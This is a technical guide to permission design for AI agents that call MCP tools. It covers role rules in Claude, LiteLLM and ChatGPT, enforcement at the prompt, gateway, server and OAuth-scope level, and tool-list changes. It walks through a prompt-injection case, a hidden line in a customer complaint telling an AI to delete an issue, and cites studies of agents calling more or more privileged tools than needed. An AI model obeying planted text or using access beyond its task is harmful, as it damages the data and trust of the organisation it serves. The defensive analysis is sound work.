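The choice of rule matters little for tools that no agent should ever call. The company's organisation-wide blocks on `delete_issue` and `export_project` hold under all three rules in the table. The choice matters when some staff need a tool and others must not have it. Additive roles are good enough when a mistaken grant does little harm, as with a duplicate bug report. If a contract forbids certain staff to export customer data, the company needs an overriding block. One role in Claude can't take away what another grants, so the company would have to keep the export tool out of every role those people hold.

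Some people can lift the organisation's limit on their own permissions. In Claude, anyone whose role includes managing identity and access can edit that role and turn on "Owner access", which gives them an Owner's administrative permissions. Anthropic advises reserving this power for trusted security and IT administrators.

### LiteLLM's intersection

LiteLLM, a gateway that sits in front of language models and MCP servers, combines lists of what is allowed instead of values on a scale. LiteLLM's *MCP Permission Management* describes six levels: the API key, the team, the end user, the agent, the internal user and the organisation. The internal user is the person who authenticated, while the end user is whoever the calling application names in the request. Each level can have a list of servers and, for each server, a list of tools. In general, a tool is available only if it appears on every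 list that exists.

If the company put its tracker behind LiteLLM, a request from the support assistant might combine these lists:

| Level | Tools on its list |
|---|---|
| Team (Support) | `search_issues`, `read_issue`, `create_issue` |
| Agent (support assistant) | `search_issues`, `read_issue`, `create_issue`, `export_project` |
| Internal user (Ana) | no list |
| Organisation | `search_issues`, `read_issue`, `create_issue`, `update_issue` |
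| Result | `search_issues`, `read_issue`, `create_issue` |

The mistaken entry for `export_project` has no effect, because neither the team nor the organisation lists it. Ana's two groups don't conflict here either, because each key belongs to one team. She gets Support's tools with a Support key and Engineering's with an Engineering key. A list on Ana herself would limit both keys. LiteLLM offers that level so that an administrator can restrict a person without finding all their keys.

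Missing lists cause trouble in LiteLLM because a level without one imposes no restriction. If no level has a list, the intersection excludes nothing and the request can reach every server. Claude instead grants nothing when nobody has configured anything, because it takes the maximum over roles and there are no roles to grant access.

A key with an empty or missing list inherits its team's list, so these keys gain access to any server that someone adds to the team's list. LiteLLM recommends stopping this inheritance by switching on `require_key_mcp_access_defined`. A key with an empty list then gets no servers, and the team's list only limits which servers a key can be explicitly given. The company is considering making this the default. An administrator can also deny a key every server by writing `no-mcp-servers` in its list, which is an official way to do what Mezmo's users did with a dummy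 pattern.

LiteLLM's scheme can also widen access. An administrator can attach an access group, a named set of servers, to a key, and LiteLLM adds those servers even if the team's list lacks them. The lists for the agent, the people and the organisation still apply afterwards. A company that relies on the team's list to limit access therefore has to check for access groups too.

An intersection also depends on identifying which lists apply. LiteLLM can identify the agent from a header in the request, and it skips the agent's list if no agent applies. A program could therefore escape its agent's limits by leaving out the header. Binding the key to the agent when creating it prevents this, because LiteLLM then applies the agent's list to every request made with that key. Only a gateway administrator can edit the lists, because an empty list in LiteLLM means no restriction and people could otherwise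 lift their own limits by emptying theirs.

### ChatGPT's separate checks

ChatGPT doesn't place access and approval on one scale. An app often comes inside a plugin, a package that can also contain skills (instructions for particular tasks). As of 2 December 2026, OpenAI treats installing the plugin and using the app as separate permissions. Ana may have the tracker's plugin installed and still be unable to use the tracker. In simplified form:

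```
can run    = plugin available AND app allowed for the member
             AND action enabled AND provider permits it
asks first = approval setting
```

Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can choose which roles may use an app, while those of Business workspaces switch it on or off for everyone. Administrators enable actions on the app itself, so if the tracker's `create_issue` action is off, giving Ana another role with access to the app won't turn it on.

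For approvals, a specific setting replaces the general one. An administrator can set a default for the workspace and a different, possibly more permissive, setting for one app. This is convenient for a harmless app, but it means the workspace default isn't a minimum level of caution. In Claude, an organisation's "Needs approval" setting on a tool does set such a minimum.

In ChatGPT, eligible members of a role marked "Disabled" can still use a plugin that contains only skills if an administrator has enabled it for the whole workspace. For these plugins, an administrator can choose which roles receive the plugin automatically. Access to the plugin doesn't expose the tracker, which a skill can't reach without the app, but it can confuse anyone who reads the role screen as a list of what people can do. The message "Disabled by admin" is also ambiguous, since the cause may be the workspace, the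 role or an app inside the plugin.

The approval settings above apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while each Workspace Agent follows the settings that its builder chose. In these agents, write actions start at "Always ask", but for some apps the builder can change this to "Never ask", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. Workspace policies still apply to the agent, OpenAI states, so a builder can't switch on an action that the workspace has disabled. However, the approval prompts that the company chose for conversations may not appear in every agent.

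Builders can restrict one agent's tool arguments in addition to the constraints that administrators set for the whole workspace, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April. A builder describes the restriction in ordinary language, such as reading only one Google Doc, and reviews the rule that ChatGPT generates from it. The rule restricts what the agent can request but not what the tool returns. For example, a builder can stop an agent from searching mail for the word "confidential", but another search may still return a message that contains it.

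### What the user may do and what the agent may do

The company still hasn't decided what the support assistant itself may do. It could let the assistant do whatever its user can do, or give it a fixed set of tools for every user, but either approach is unsafe on its own.

If the assistant inherits Ana's access, it can update issues during a support shift because she is an engineer. Hidden instructions in a customer complaint could then cause it to use rights that are unrelated to support. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a user who connects GitHub with an older type of access token that carries the broad `repo` scope. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. The paper also cites a test with 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between tools with more and less privilege. Even without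 an attacker, six of the 11 models chose a more privileged tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases, so agents can't be relied on to avoid using access they don't need.

If the assistant has a fixed set of tools and the system doesn't check the user's permissions, users can do things through the assistant that they aren't allowed to do themselves. Suppose Ben, a contractor, may read issues but not create them. He could ask the assistant to create one for him, and the request would succeed because the assistant has permission to create issues.

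The answer is to allow only what both the user and the agent may do. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a task grant as a part of the user's authority that the user delegates to an agent, within the organisation's policy. Ben can't delegate a right he doesn't have, and Ana doesn't have to delegate all of hers. With the values from before, the effective permission is the minimum of the user's and the agent's:

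| Tool | Ana, after roles and organisation | Through the support assistant | Through the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | always allow | always allow | always allow |
| `read_issue` | always allow | always allow | always allow |
| `create_issue` | needs approval | needs approval | blocked |
| `update_issue` | needs approval | blocked | needs approval |
| `delete_issue` | blocked | blocked | blocked |
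| `export_project` | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Here the company has given the assistant the tools to search, read and create, and the coding agent the tools to search, read and update. The assistant therefore can't update an issue when Ana asks it to during a support shift, but she can make the change through the coding agent or by hand. Claude's documented formula doesn't include a separate grant for each such agent, so role settings alone wouldn't produce this table. LiteLLM's agent lists could produce the tool restrictions but not the approval prompts.

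*Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes that agents act only under a user's delegation and reuse existing access rules, so that an employee's assistant inherits the employee's rights to documents. The company then writes only the agent's narrower limits and doesn't have to copy every user's rights into the permission system.

The same reasoning applies when one agent passes work to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for privileges to shrink at each step and for rules about which permissions an agent may pass on. If the coding agent asks a helper to look for duplicate bugs, the helper needs to search and read bug reports but not to update them. Withdrawing access is harder when several people or agents have delegated to the same helper. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains valid.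 This is the additive rule again, with the same drawback that withdrawing one grant may change nothing.

Combining permissions separately for each tool also doesn't prevent harm from two permitted calls made in sequence. Ana and her agent may both be allowed to read complaints and send email, but that doesn't mean the agent may email the complaints to an outsider. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to access a document need not include permission to transmit it. Some of the systems they survey therefore keep a history of the session and reject forbidden combinations of actions.

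### How a shared credential breaks the intersection

The provider often supplies the user's half of the intersection. When Ana connects her own tracker account, the tracker identifies requests as hers and applies her rights. With a shared credential, all requests come from the same account, whoever makes them. Unless the client or a gateway checks the user separately, the user's rights don't affect the combined permissions.

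Builders of Workspace Agents choose between these arrangements for each app. They can have each person sign in (an "end-user account") or have everyone who runs the agent use one connection (an "agent-owned account"). An agent in the chat service Slack must use shared connections because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. The agent can be set to respond to every message in a channel, so joining the channel may be enough to use the agent's connections.

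Suppose an engineering lead builds the support assistant with a personal tracker account and adds it to a Slack channel. If the agent has the `create_issue` action, Ben can create issues with the lead's rights, and the tracker cannot identify him as the requester. OpenAI warns that people who use such an agent may be able to see data or take actions as its creator. It has a separate role permission for publishing agents with these connections, and advises builders to use a service account (one that belongs to no person) with only the access the agent needs.

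With a service account, the agent no longer uses the lead's private rights, but Ben's own permissions still aren't checked. Everyone in the channel can do whatever the account can do, so the account's rights have to suit the least trusted person who can reach the agent. If Ben may only read issues, the company can make the account read-only, keep him out of the channel, or run a separate assistant for staff who may create issues.

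## Where a permission is enforced

The company has blocked `delete_issue` for every agent, but that record has no effect until some program reads it and turns a call away. Take one attempt. A customer complaint contains a hidden line that tells any AI reading it to delete issue 4127. Ana, on a support shift, asks the support assistant to summarize the day's complaints, so the assistant reads the hidden line too. Ana's own tracker account has the right to delete issues. Six places could still prevent the deletion:

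| Place | Information available there | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The whole conversation, planted text included | Some attempts | Anything the model does anyway |
| Filtered tool list | Who requested the list | A model choosing a tool it was never shown | Calls from programs that know the tool's name |
| Client's call check | Tool, arguments, user, conversation | Forbidden calls from this client | Calls from other clients |
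| Gateway | Tool, arguments, caller's identity | Forbidden calls routed through it | Calls that go straight to the server |
| Server | Tool, arguments, token, the tracker's own data | Forbidden calls from any client | An agent misusing rights its user really has |
| Provider's credential | The operation and the token's scopes | Operations outside the scopes | Everything a broad scope covers |

### An instruction in the prompt

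The company can write "never delete issues" into the assistant's instructions. The model then reads that sentence and the planted one in the same conversation, and only its own judgment determines which it follows. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, object that this leaves the component that interprets untrusted text in charge of enforcing its own limits. An attack that misleads the model can therefore also disable those limits.

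Agents also do more than people ask even when nobody is attacking them. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in eight areas that involve private data, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. A request to "check my balance" needs one tool, but a banking agent may also fetch transactions, savings and card details. Two annotators marked the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the literal wording of each of 240 requests. Zhang and colleagues then paraphrased the requests so that each had a precise, a moderately specific and a vague version, 720 in all. A program scored every run by comparing the tools the agent called with the marked set.

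Seven models each ran all the requests three times. On average, they called 1.72 times as many tools as they needed, ranging from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. They stayed close to the minimum when a request was precise but called 2.7 times as many tools as needed when it was vague. The standard is strict, since a helpful assistant might reasonably anticipate the next step. But people who judged 340 of the extra calls found 71.2% unwanted and 11.8% wanted.

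Zhang and colleagues then tried five additions to the prompt. The best was a permission list that named exactly the tools in the marked set. With it, the models called 0.96 times as many tools as needed and included 95% of the needed ones, so they made almost no unneeded calls. Telling the agent to ask for clarification lowered the ratio to 1.09, but the agent called only 74% of the needed tools, partly because the benchmark counts a clarifying question as no call. Having the agent restate the user's intent first didn't help (the ratio was 1.74).

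No administrator can write an exact list for each request in advance. When Zhang and colleagues put spare tools on the list, the number of extra calls grew roughly in proportion to the number of spare tools. The support assistant's list always has spare tools, because it permits three and looking up an issue takes one. The result is encouraging for `delete_issue`, which would be on no list, since a model that nobody is manipulating will probably leave it alone. However, the benchmark contained no planted instructions, so it doesn't show what happens after the assistant reads the complaint.

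Zhang and colleagues also had agents check their own plans. On the less precise requests, agents without this check called 2.28 times as many tools as needed. When agents justified each planned call and then removed the unjustified ones, the ratio fell to 1.68, but the share of needed tools they called also fell, from 94% to 89%. Justifying calls without removing any raised the ratio to 2.42.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

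If `delete_issue` is missing from the list, the model has no definition for it and will normally do something else. A shorter list also reduces unneeded calls. In a further test by Zhang and colleagues, excess calls rose as the number of available tools grew from four to 24, then levelled off at about twice the necessary number.

But the planted line can contain the tool's name. If the model copies it into a call, and the client forwards any name it receives, the call reaches a server that still offers the tool. Millstone and colleagues likewise say of their own design that as long as a tool remains callable, something has to check the path that executes it. Their production system trims and rewrites the tool list for each agent to steer the model, then applies every restriction again to each call.

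A shared cache can also undermine per-caller filtering. Since July 2026, a server has had to mark each tool list as "public" or "private" to show whether shared intermediaries may store it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that gives Support a shorter list than Engineering should mark both as private. Otherwise, a shared cache could give Support the list that Engineering fetched.

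Enforcing a permission also means choosing how much to reveal when a request is refused. Apollo GraphQL's *GraphOS Agent Services*, a product in private preview that restricts access to data fields, can respond to a denied request by hiding the field, returning an error that mentions a rule, or letting the agent ask an administrator for access. Hiding suits a field whose existence is sensitive. For `delete_issue`, an error is more useful because someone in the company can then find out that an agent tried to delete something.

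The client checks each call after the model has written it and before anything leaves the client. This check can compare the call's arguments with a rule, and it is usually the only place that can show Ana a prompt, but it covers only that client.

*Copilot Studio: Scoped for the Agent, Open to the URL* (Gomez, November 2026) describes what that limit can mean in practice. For a conference demo, Gomez used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, to make agents for sales, finance and inventory. All three used one custom server with eight tools. The sales agent could call four of the tools and the other agents two each, with no overlap. Copilot Studio enforced these permissions. The finance agent could not look up inventory, even if someone planted text instructing it to, because the tool was not in its catalog.

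Gomez then looked in the server's code for the matching check and found that the server authenticated nobody. The connector definition specified no authentication either, so Copilot Studio had no credential to send. While the server was online, anyone who had its address could call all eight tools. Gomez blames the setup and not Microsoft's product, which did what its documentation describes. This was a demo, and Gomez reports no attack, so the case doesn't show how common such servers are. Administrators can still apply its lesson to any setting by asking what enforces the setting when the caller is not the agent.

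### At the gateway

A gateway can apply one rule to the support assistant, the coding agent and a nightly script. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a post from a company that sells authorization software, sets out a sensible order: the gateway validates the request's headers, authenticates the token, identifies the method and tool, asks a policy service for a decision, and only then forwards the call.

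The July revision of MCP makes the third step easier. Every request over HTTP must now carry its method and the tool's name in two headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, so the gateway can refuse `tools/call` for `delete_issue` without reading the body. A dishonest client could put `search_issues` in the header and `delete_issue` in the body, so servers must reject requests in which the two disagree, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained when announcing the release candidate. A gateway that reads only headers depends on the server for this check, so in front of an older server it should read the body too. Servers can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers. If the tracker's server did this with `project`, the gateway could apply the company's rule about customer bugs without reading the body.

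None of this helps if callers can go around the gateway. monday.com, which makes project-management software, has a guide called *Integrating monday MCP with Copilot Studio using a Custom App* for companies that want to connect Copilot Studio through their own app. It tells administrators to switch off the standard hosted connector, because users can otherwise use that connector to bypass the app. A gateway may also cover only some of an agent's tools. The access rules in NeuralTrust's gateway apply only to the MCP tools that the gateway itself publishes, although a separate product screens everything the agent runs.

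Enforcement at a gateway also depends on who holds the credential. In one mode of TrueFoundry's gateway, the client obtains a token for the MCP server and the gateway forwards it unchanged. If the server also accepts connections from elsewhere, a client could presumably use that token to connect to it directly. Millstone and colleagues avoid this by keeping the credential behind the gateway, so the agent never holds it.

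### Prompt rules and outside enforcement compared

Millstone and colleagues argue for enforcement outside the agent because a credential doesn't specify which reads a task needs. An employee who can read 20 projects usually opens only the one the job concerns. An agent with the same token can read all 20, and the server will accept every read. The model is a poor choice for deciding which reads belong to the task because planted text can influence it, and the server can't decide because it can check only what the credential allows.

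One design places a proxy between the agent and the service. The platform identifies the calling agent to the proxy, so an agent can't escape its limits by giving another name in its arguments. The proxy denies every call that the data owner's policy doesn't permit. A separate policy for the agent can add restrictions but can't permit calls that the owner's policy denies. The proxy can also hold a call for a decision made outside the agent's control, narrow a query, or remove fields from a response before the model reads it.

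To test a simplified version, Millstone and colleagues wrote 71 tasks for simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT requests. They ran 3,621 trials with two Claude and two GPT models. The main comparison was between a minimal prompt, a prompt with six rules for handling data, and the same six rules with the proxy added:

| Share of trials | Minimal prompt | Six rules | Six rules and proxy |
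|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Agent completed a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did the requested job | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did allowed work with no failure or disclosure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With the rules in the prompt, the models revealed far less protected data in their answers, but they still received almost as much of it as before. The rate of forbidden changes, the measure closest to deleting an issue, fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. With every scenario weighted equally, adding the proxy to the rules reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

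The difference was larger in 20 of the tasks, where another model played an attacker who adapted to each reply. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 runs with the rules alone and in two of 227 with the proxy. Millstone and colleagues also tried a reviewer model that checked the assistant's outgoing messages. On the one model they tested it with, 58.6% of trials still failed, because the reviewer acted after the data had reached the assistant and any change had gone through.

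Agents did the requested job less often with the proxy, partly because 12 of the tasks asked for something the policy denied or put on hold. On the 54 tasks that the proxy let through in altered form, agents completed the job 71.7% of the time, according to the judging model. Only five tasks went through unaltered, too few to estimate how often such a proxy would interfere with ordinary work. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version in production. They acknowledge that the proxy enforces the policy it is given even if that policy is mistaken.

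A few leaks remained. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the agent worked out a protected email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another, it searched on a hidden field and inferred the contents from the number of matches. Blocking `delete_issue` is easier than keeping data secret, because a deletion that the proxy refuses doesn't happen, whatever the model infers.

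### What the server can decide

A check in the tracker's server applies to every client and gateway, and to a stranger who has only the server's address. The specification's chapter on tools requires such checks, but the sign-in mechanism in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) is optional. A server like the one in Gomez's demo can therefore work with every client without anyone getting a warning.

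The server's weakness is that it has no record of the company's rule against the support assistant deleting issues. It receives a valid token for Ana, whose account may delete issues, and a well-formed request to delete one. Clients are supposed to name themselves in each request, so the server could try to refuse deletions from the assistant, but the client supplies that name itself and could send a different one. A separate credential for each agent would be more reliable.

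A shared credential also prevents the server from checking the user's own rights. Copilot Studio lets agents run on their maker's credentials by default, according to Agility CMS, which makes software for managing websites. An administrator can require end-user credentials instead. This change affects existing agents immediately and breaks scheduled agents, because no user is there to sign in.

However, a server can draw distinctions that a list of tools can't express. Gomez considered replacing the eight custom tools with Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, which has seven generic database tools. An agent with permission for its `read_records` tool can read every kind of record that the server exposes, so the switch would remove the separate grants for sales, finance and inventory. Microsoft's server instead has its own rules for each kind of record and each field, which apply whichever tool the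 agent calls. A developer can also register a stored database procedure as a named tool, which makes a narrow grant possible again.

In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, GitHub enforces permissions for agent workflows in three places. The MCP server is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes, and a gateway allowlist determines which tools the agent gets. If the tracker worked like this, an assistant that followed the planted line would be calling a server that can't delete anything.

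### Scopes and consent

The last obstacle is the credential that the tracker issued when Ana connected her account. It is usually an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a program act on somebody's account without the password, and a scope is a named limit on what the program may do there, such as `issues:read`. The current MCP revision dates from 28 July 2026, and its successor is due on 30 March 2027, according to Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*. Under the current revision, a client connects to a protected server over HTTP in these steps:

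1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with status 401 and should name the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client finds out which authorization server issues tokens for this MCP server and opens its sign-in page in a browser.
3. Ana signs in and approves the scopes that the client asks for. This approval is her consent.
4. The authorization server issues a token meant for this one MCP server, and the client attaches it to every request.

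The client should request only the scopes the server named. If the server named none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but if a provider puts all its scopes there, Ana is asked to approve all of them on her first consent screen.

When a later call needs more scopes, the server should answer with status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the scopes required. The client then requests a new token that combines its earlier scopes with the new ones. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July revision clarified that clients should keep the earlier scopes. This suits agents that work for hours across several systems, but the token's reach grows with each such request and nothing in the procedure reduces it again. The other authorization changes in July cover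 matters such as how clients register and how they check who issued a response, not which tools a token can reach.

Not every client has offered the full procedure. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in February that the only way to approve more scopes was to log out completely and start again. Users who want to avoid this have a reason to approve every scope the first time.

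WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, points out that the procedure the specification calls "step-up authorization" concerns only scopes. Despite its name, it doesn't require a fresh check on the person. In WorkOS's example, an agent calls `delete_production_database` three hours after the user granted `admin:write`. The call proceeds because the token is valid and has sufficient scope, and MCP has no standard way for the server to require human confirmation first. The same applies to Ana's call if her token already allows writing to the tracker.

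### Why scopes don't match tools

The tracker might define just two scopes:

| Scope | Tools it covers | Of these, the support assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| `issues:read` | `search_issues`, `read_issue`, `export_project` | `search_issues`, `read_issue` |
| `issues:write` | `create_issue`, `update_issue`, `delete_issue` | `create_issue` |

To let the assistant create issues, the company has to accept a token that can also delete them. The provider decides which permissions each scope includes, and the customer can't separate them. Some providers offer only one scope. Seismic, which makes software for sales teams, uses `seismic.mcp` for all its Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools. An MCP tool definition has no field for scopes, so an administrator who reads the list of tools can't tell which scope `delete_issue` requires.

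One tool can also need different scopes for different calls. If a provider had one scope for customers and another for subscriptions, the scope required by a general write tool like Stripe's `stripe_api_write` would depend on what the call changed. MCP lets a server determine the required scopes from the call's arguments. A credential with only the customer scope would then let the tool change customers but not subscriptions, whereas an on-off switch for the tool would allow or block both.

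Microsoft's consent process adds a further difficulty. Some ChatGPT actions for Outlook, Teams and SharePoint need permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data. OpenAI describes the procedure on its page for administrators (2 December 2026). A ChatGPT administrator first reviews the permissions, each listed with the actions that depend on it. The administrator can switch off optional permissions, but can remove a required one only by disabling every selected action that uses it, including any in other Microsoft apps. The request then goes to an administrator of the company's Microsoft directory, who has no checkboxes for individual permissions and can only accept or cancel the whole request.

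The request may include permissions for actions that ChatGPT doesn't have yet. OpenAI marks these actions "Upcoming" and includes them so that administrators can review the permissions in advance. A company that accepts the request consents to these permissions before the tools exist.

Disabling a tool after a token is issued doesn't reduce the token's permissions. In ChatGPT, changing the policy for future actions leaves existing provider consent in place. If an administrator switched off all three of the tracker's write tools in the client, Ana's token would still contain `issues:write`, and any other program that held the token could delete issue 4127. Preventing that requires issuing a narrower token or revoking the old one.

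Anthropic has a beta feature that lets companies control scopes centrally. According to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*, an administrator connects a supported service through the company's identity provider (the system that manages staff accounts), chooses which scopes Claude may request, and can narrow them for particular roles. Support could then have a read-only token while Engineering has one that allows writing. The feature can't subdivide a provider's scopes, so it couldn't separate permission to create an issue from permission to delete one in this tracker. Existing sessions last until their access token expires or somebody revokes it.

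### Calls that central controls never reach

Even a company that uses all six places leaves some routes open:

- A member may run a server on a work computer. The client starts it as a local program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, so no request passes through the gateway. MCP tells such servers to take their credentials from the computer's environment and not to follow the OAuth procedure. If Ana ran a tracker server this way with a personal key, the remaining limits would be her client's own settings, such as a locked list of servers in Claude Code, and whatever the tracker lets that key do.

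- Members can add personal connectors in Claude alongside those that the company manages. If an administrator leaves both individual sign-in and managed authorization on for the same connector, Claude offers individual sign-in whenever the managed route fails. Administrators can require the managed route instead.

- A member may connect a work account to a personal ChatGPT workspace, where none of the company's settings apply. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to block such connections for their email domain (2 December 2026). The block covers only a list of supported apps and doesn't disconnect accounts that members have already connected.

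- Some ChatGPT apps have no controls for individual actions. The administrator can then only allow or withhold the whole app.

- MCP servers can offer more than tools. They can also publish resources, which are documents or records that a client reads with a different request. Millstone and colleagues note that resources, prompts and streamed responses each need separate handling, which their prototype doesn't have. A rule that blocks `read_issue` would not stop a client from reading the same issue as a resource.

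- An agent may reach the tracker without MCP. A coding agent with a shell can send requests to the tracker's ordinary programming interface if it finds a key in a file, and an agent that operates Ana's browser can press the delete button on the tracker's website. A rule about `delete_issue` applies to neither, and the tracker would treat both as Ana.

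## How providers change their tool lists, and how often

So far the tracker has offered the same six tools. Suppose its provider now adds a seventh, `bulk_update_issues`, which edits up to a hundred issues in one call. The company has no record of it and may not hear about it for weeks, but its agents could receive it within minutes. How soon they receive it depends on whether the server announces the change and how the client responds.

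### How a change reaches the agent

Under the current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, an announced change takes four steps:

1. The server declares a capability called `listChanged`, which means that it can announce changes to its tools.
2. The client opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and asks for notices about the tool list. The server confirms which kinds of notice it will send.
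3. When the tools change, the server should send `notifications/tools/list_changed`.
4. The client sends a new `tools/list` request and replaces its old list.

The notice contains no details of the change, so a client has to compare the old and new lists to discover that `bulk_update_issues` is new. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send notices that a client hasn't requested, so a client that never opens the stream receives none. The server also doesn't resend notices that the client missed. After a broken connection, the client has to resubscribe and fetch the list again, according to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Python kit.

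Clients can also rely on the cache time that the server attaches to each list. In Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a list counts as fresh while

```
now < time received + ttlMs
```

where `ttlMs` is the cache time in milliseconds. With a cache time of five minutes, a client that fetched the tracker's list at 9:58 can use it until 10:03, even if the provider added the new tool at 10:00. It then fetches a new list the next time it needs one. A change notice ends the waiting period early. If the new request fails, however, the client may go on using the old list, so the protocol sets no maximum age. Long lists arrive in pages with separate cache times, and a client that refreshes only one page can end up with duplicates or gaps.

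*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced cache times, explains why notices weren't enough. Many clients and servers have trouble keeping streams open, and a client that receives notices still can't tell whether a list usually changes once a day or once a second. McCaffrey says a malicious server could set a very long cache time to keep clients on an old list, but considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore the value.

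Under the July revision, a server can still vary its tool list by the caller's credential, but no longer by the connection or by earlier requests on it. An administrator who inspects the tracker with a broad credential may therefore see tools that Ana's client never receives. Ana's client may also receive tools that the administrator doesn't see, for instance if the provider is testing a new tool on a few accounts, including Ana's.

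In *Agent Behavior for Tool Resynchronization*, BigCommerce, which makes software for online shops, says a user's tools change when the user signs in or out, the user's role changes, BigCommerce switches a feature on or off, or the server's configuration changes. The last two produce no signal. Shortly before the July revision, BigCommerce's server sent neither change notices nor cache times. The company suggested that agents fetch the tool list again after reconnecting, after certain errors, and about every 60 seconds in long sessions. Agents could also fetch it at the start of each conversation turn.

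If a client with an old list calls a tool that the provider has removed, the server returns an error. The specification's example uses the code -32602 and the message "Unknown tool", whereas BigCommerce uses -32601. A client that fetches the list again after only one of these codes will not update its list when a server returns the other.

Calling a tool that has changed may produce no error, because a call contains the tool's name and arguments but no version number. If an issue tracker's provider rewrites `update_issue` and the old arguments are still valid, a client that has the old definition will run the new version.

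### Clients that reload and clients that wait

Clients respond differently to the same notice. In *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature*, seuros describes testing Dictator, a server that offers one setup tool at first and adds the others after setup. Dictator sent the notice, but Claude Code kept its old list until the developer reconnected by hand. In the meantime, the model ran Dictator through the shell, so the outdated list didn't prevent the agent from using the program.

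The following table combines seuros's account, which the developer updated in February 2026, with those in a December 2025 code change to the editor Zed (*Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*) and a feature request on Cursor's forum (*MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*).

| Client | Response to a change notice |
|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.0 and later | Reloads at once, according to seuros |
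| Crush | Reloads at once |
| Opencode | Reloads at once |
| Zed | Reloads at once |
| Cursor's command-line tool | Keeps the old list until restart |
| OpenAI's Codex (February 2026) | Keeps the old list |

The entry for Claude Code is disputed, because the user who wrote the Cursor request reports that Claude Code also ignored the notice. The request includes a test that would show whether any given version ignores it. In the test, a small server starts with one tool, `trigger_refresh`, which sends the notice and adds a second tool, `hello_world`. If the agent can't call `hello_world` until the session restarts, the client ignored the notice.

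The entry for Codex may be out of date. OpenAI declined seuros's fix because it accepts outside code only by invitation. *MCP Goes Stateless* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's command-line version added optional support for the July revision of MCP on 7 August.

A client may also fetch the list for reasons unrelated to the protocol. In an earlier forum report, *MCP client update tools*, a user found that Cursor ignored the notice but requested the list again when its configuration file's timestamp changed.

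Even a restart doesn't guarantee a current tool list. According to Anthropic's documentation (20 November 2026), Claude Code has an optional cache that saves a server's tools between sessions. With the cache on, Claude Code can start with the saved list and connect to the server only when the model first calls one of that server's tools. Disabling the server or clearing its sign-in discards the saved list. The cache is off by default, but Anthropic is gradually turning it on for some accounts.

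Servers vary as well. GitLab, which hosts source code, planned for its server to send a notice whenever its developers add, remove or modify a tool (*Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint*).

Ana's two agents can therefore have different tools on the same day, even though both connect to the same tracker. A client that is slow to reload only delays the arrival of `bulk_update_issues`, so the company still needs a rule about new tools, which the next section covers.

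### Kinds of change

A new tool is only one of the changes that the company could find after fetching the tracker's list again:

| Change | Example in the tracker | Difference that the client can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool added | `bulk_update_issues` appears | A new name |
| Tool removed | The provider withdraws `export_project` | A missing name |
| Tool renamed | `delete_issue` becomes `remove_issue` | A missing name and a new one |
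| Tool replaced | `edit_issue`, with different arguments, takes over from `update_issue` | A missing name and a new one |
| Description edited | `search_issues` now advises reading every result | Different text under the same name |
| Argument added | `create_issue` accepts `visibility` | A new field in the input schema |
| Default altered | `export_project` now includes attachments unless told not to | A different value, if the schema states the default |
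| Endpoint moved | The server moves to another host | None in the tool list |

Renaming a tool looks the same to the client as replacing it, because a tool definition has no field for a former name. GitLab's developers have used an alias for renamed tools, but such an alias is specific to one provider's software. A tool's behavior can also change while its definition stays the same, which a later section covers.

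*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the changes that developers make to MCP servers in practice into 18 patterns, although two of them have the same definition. The study collected the published versions of servers from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and kept the 515 servers that still ran. These had 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools. The study also followed servers hosted on Smithery, a platform for MCP servers.

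The six most common patterns were the same in both collections:

- a new description for a tool
- a new tool
- a new description for an argument
- a new optional argument
- a tool replaced by a new implementation
- a new description for a tool together with a new optional argument

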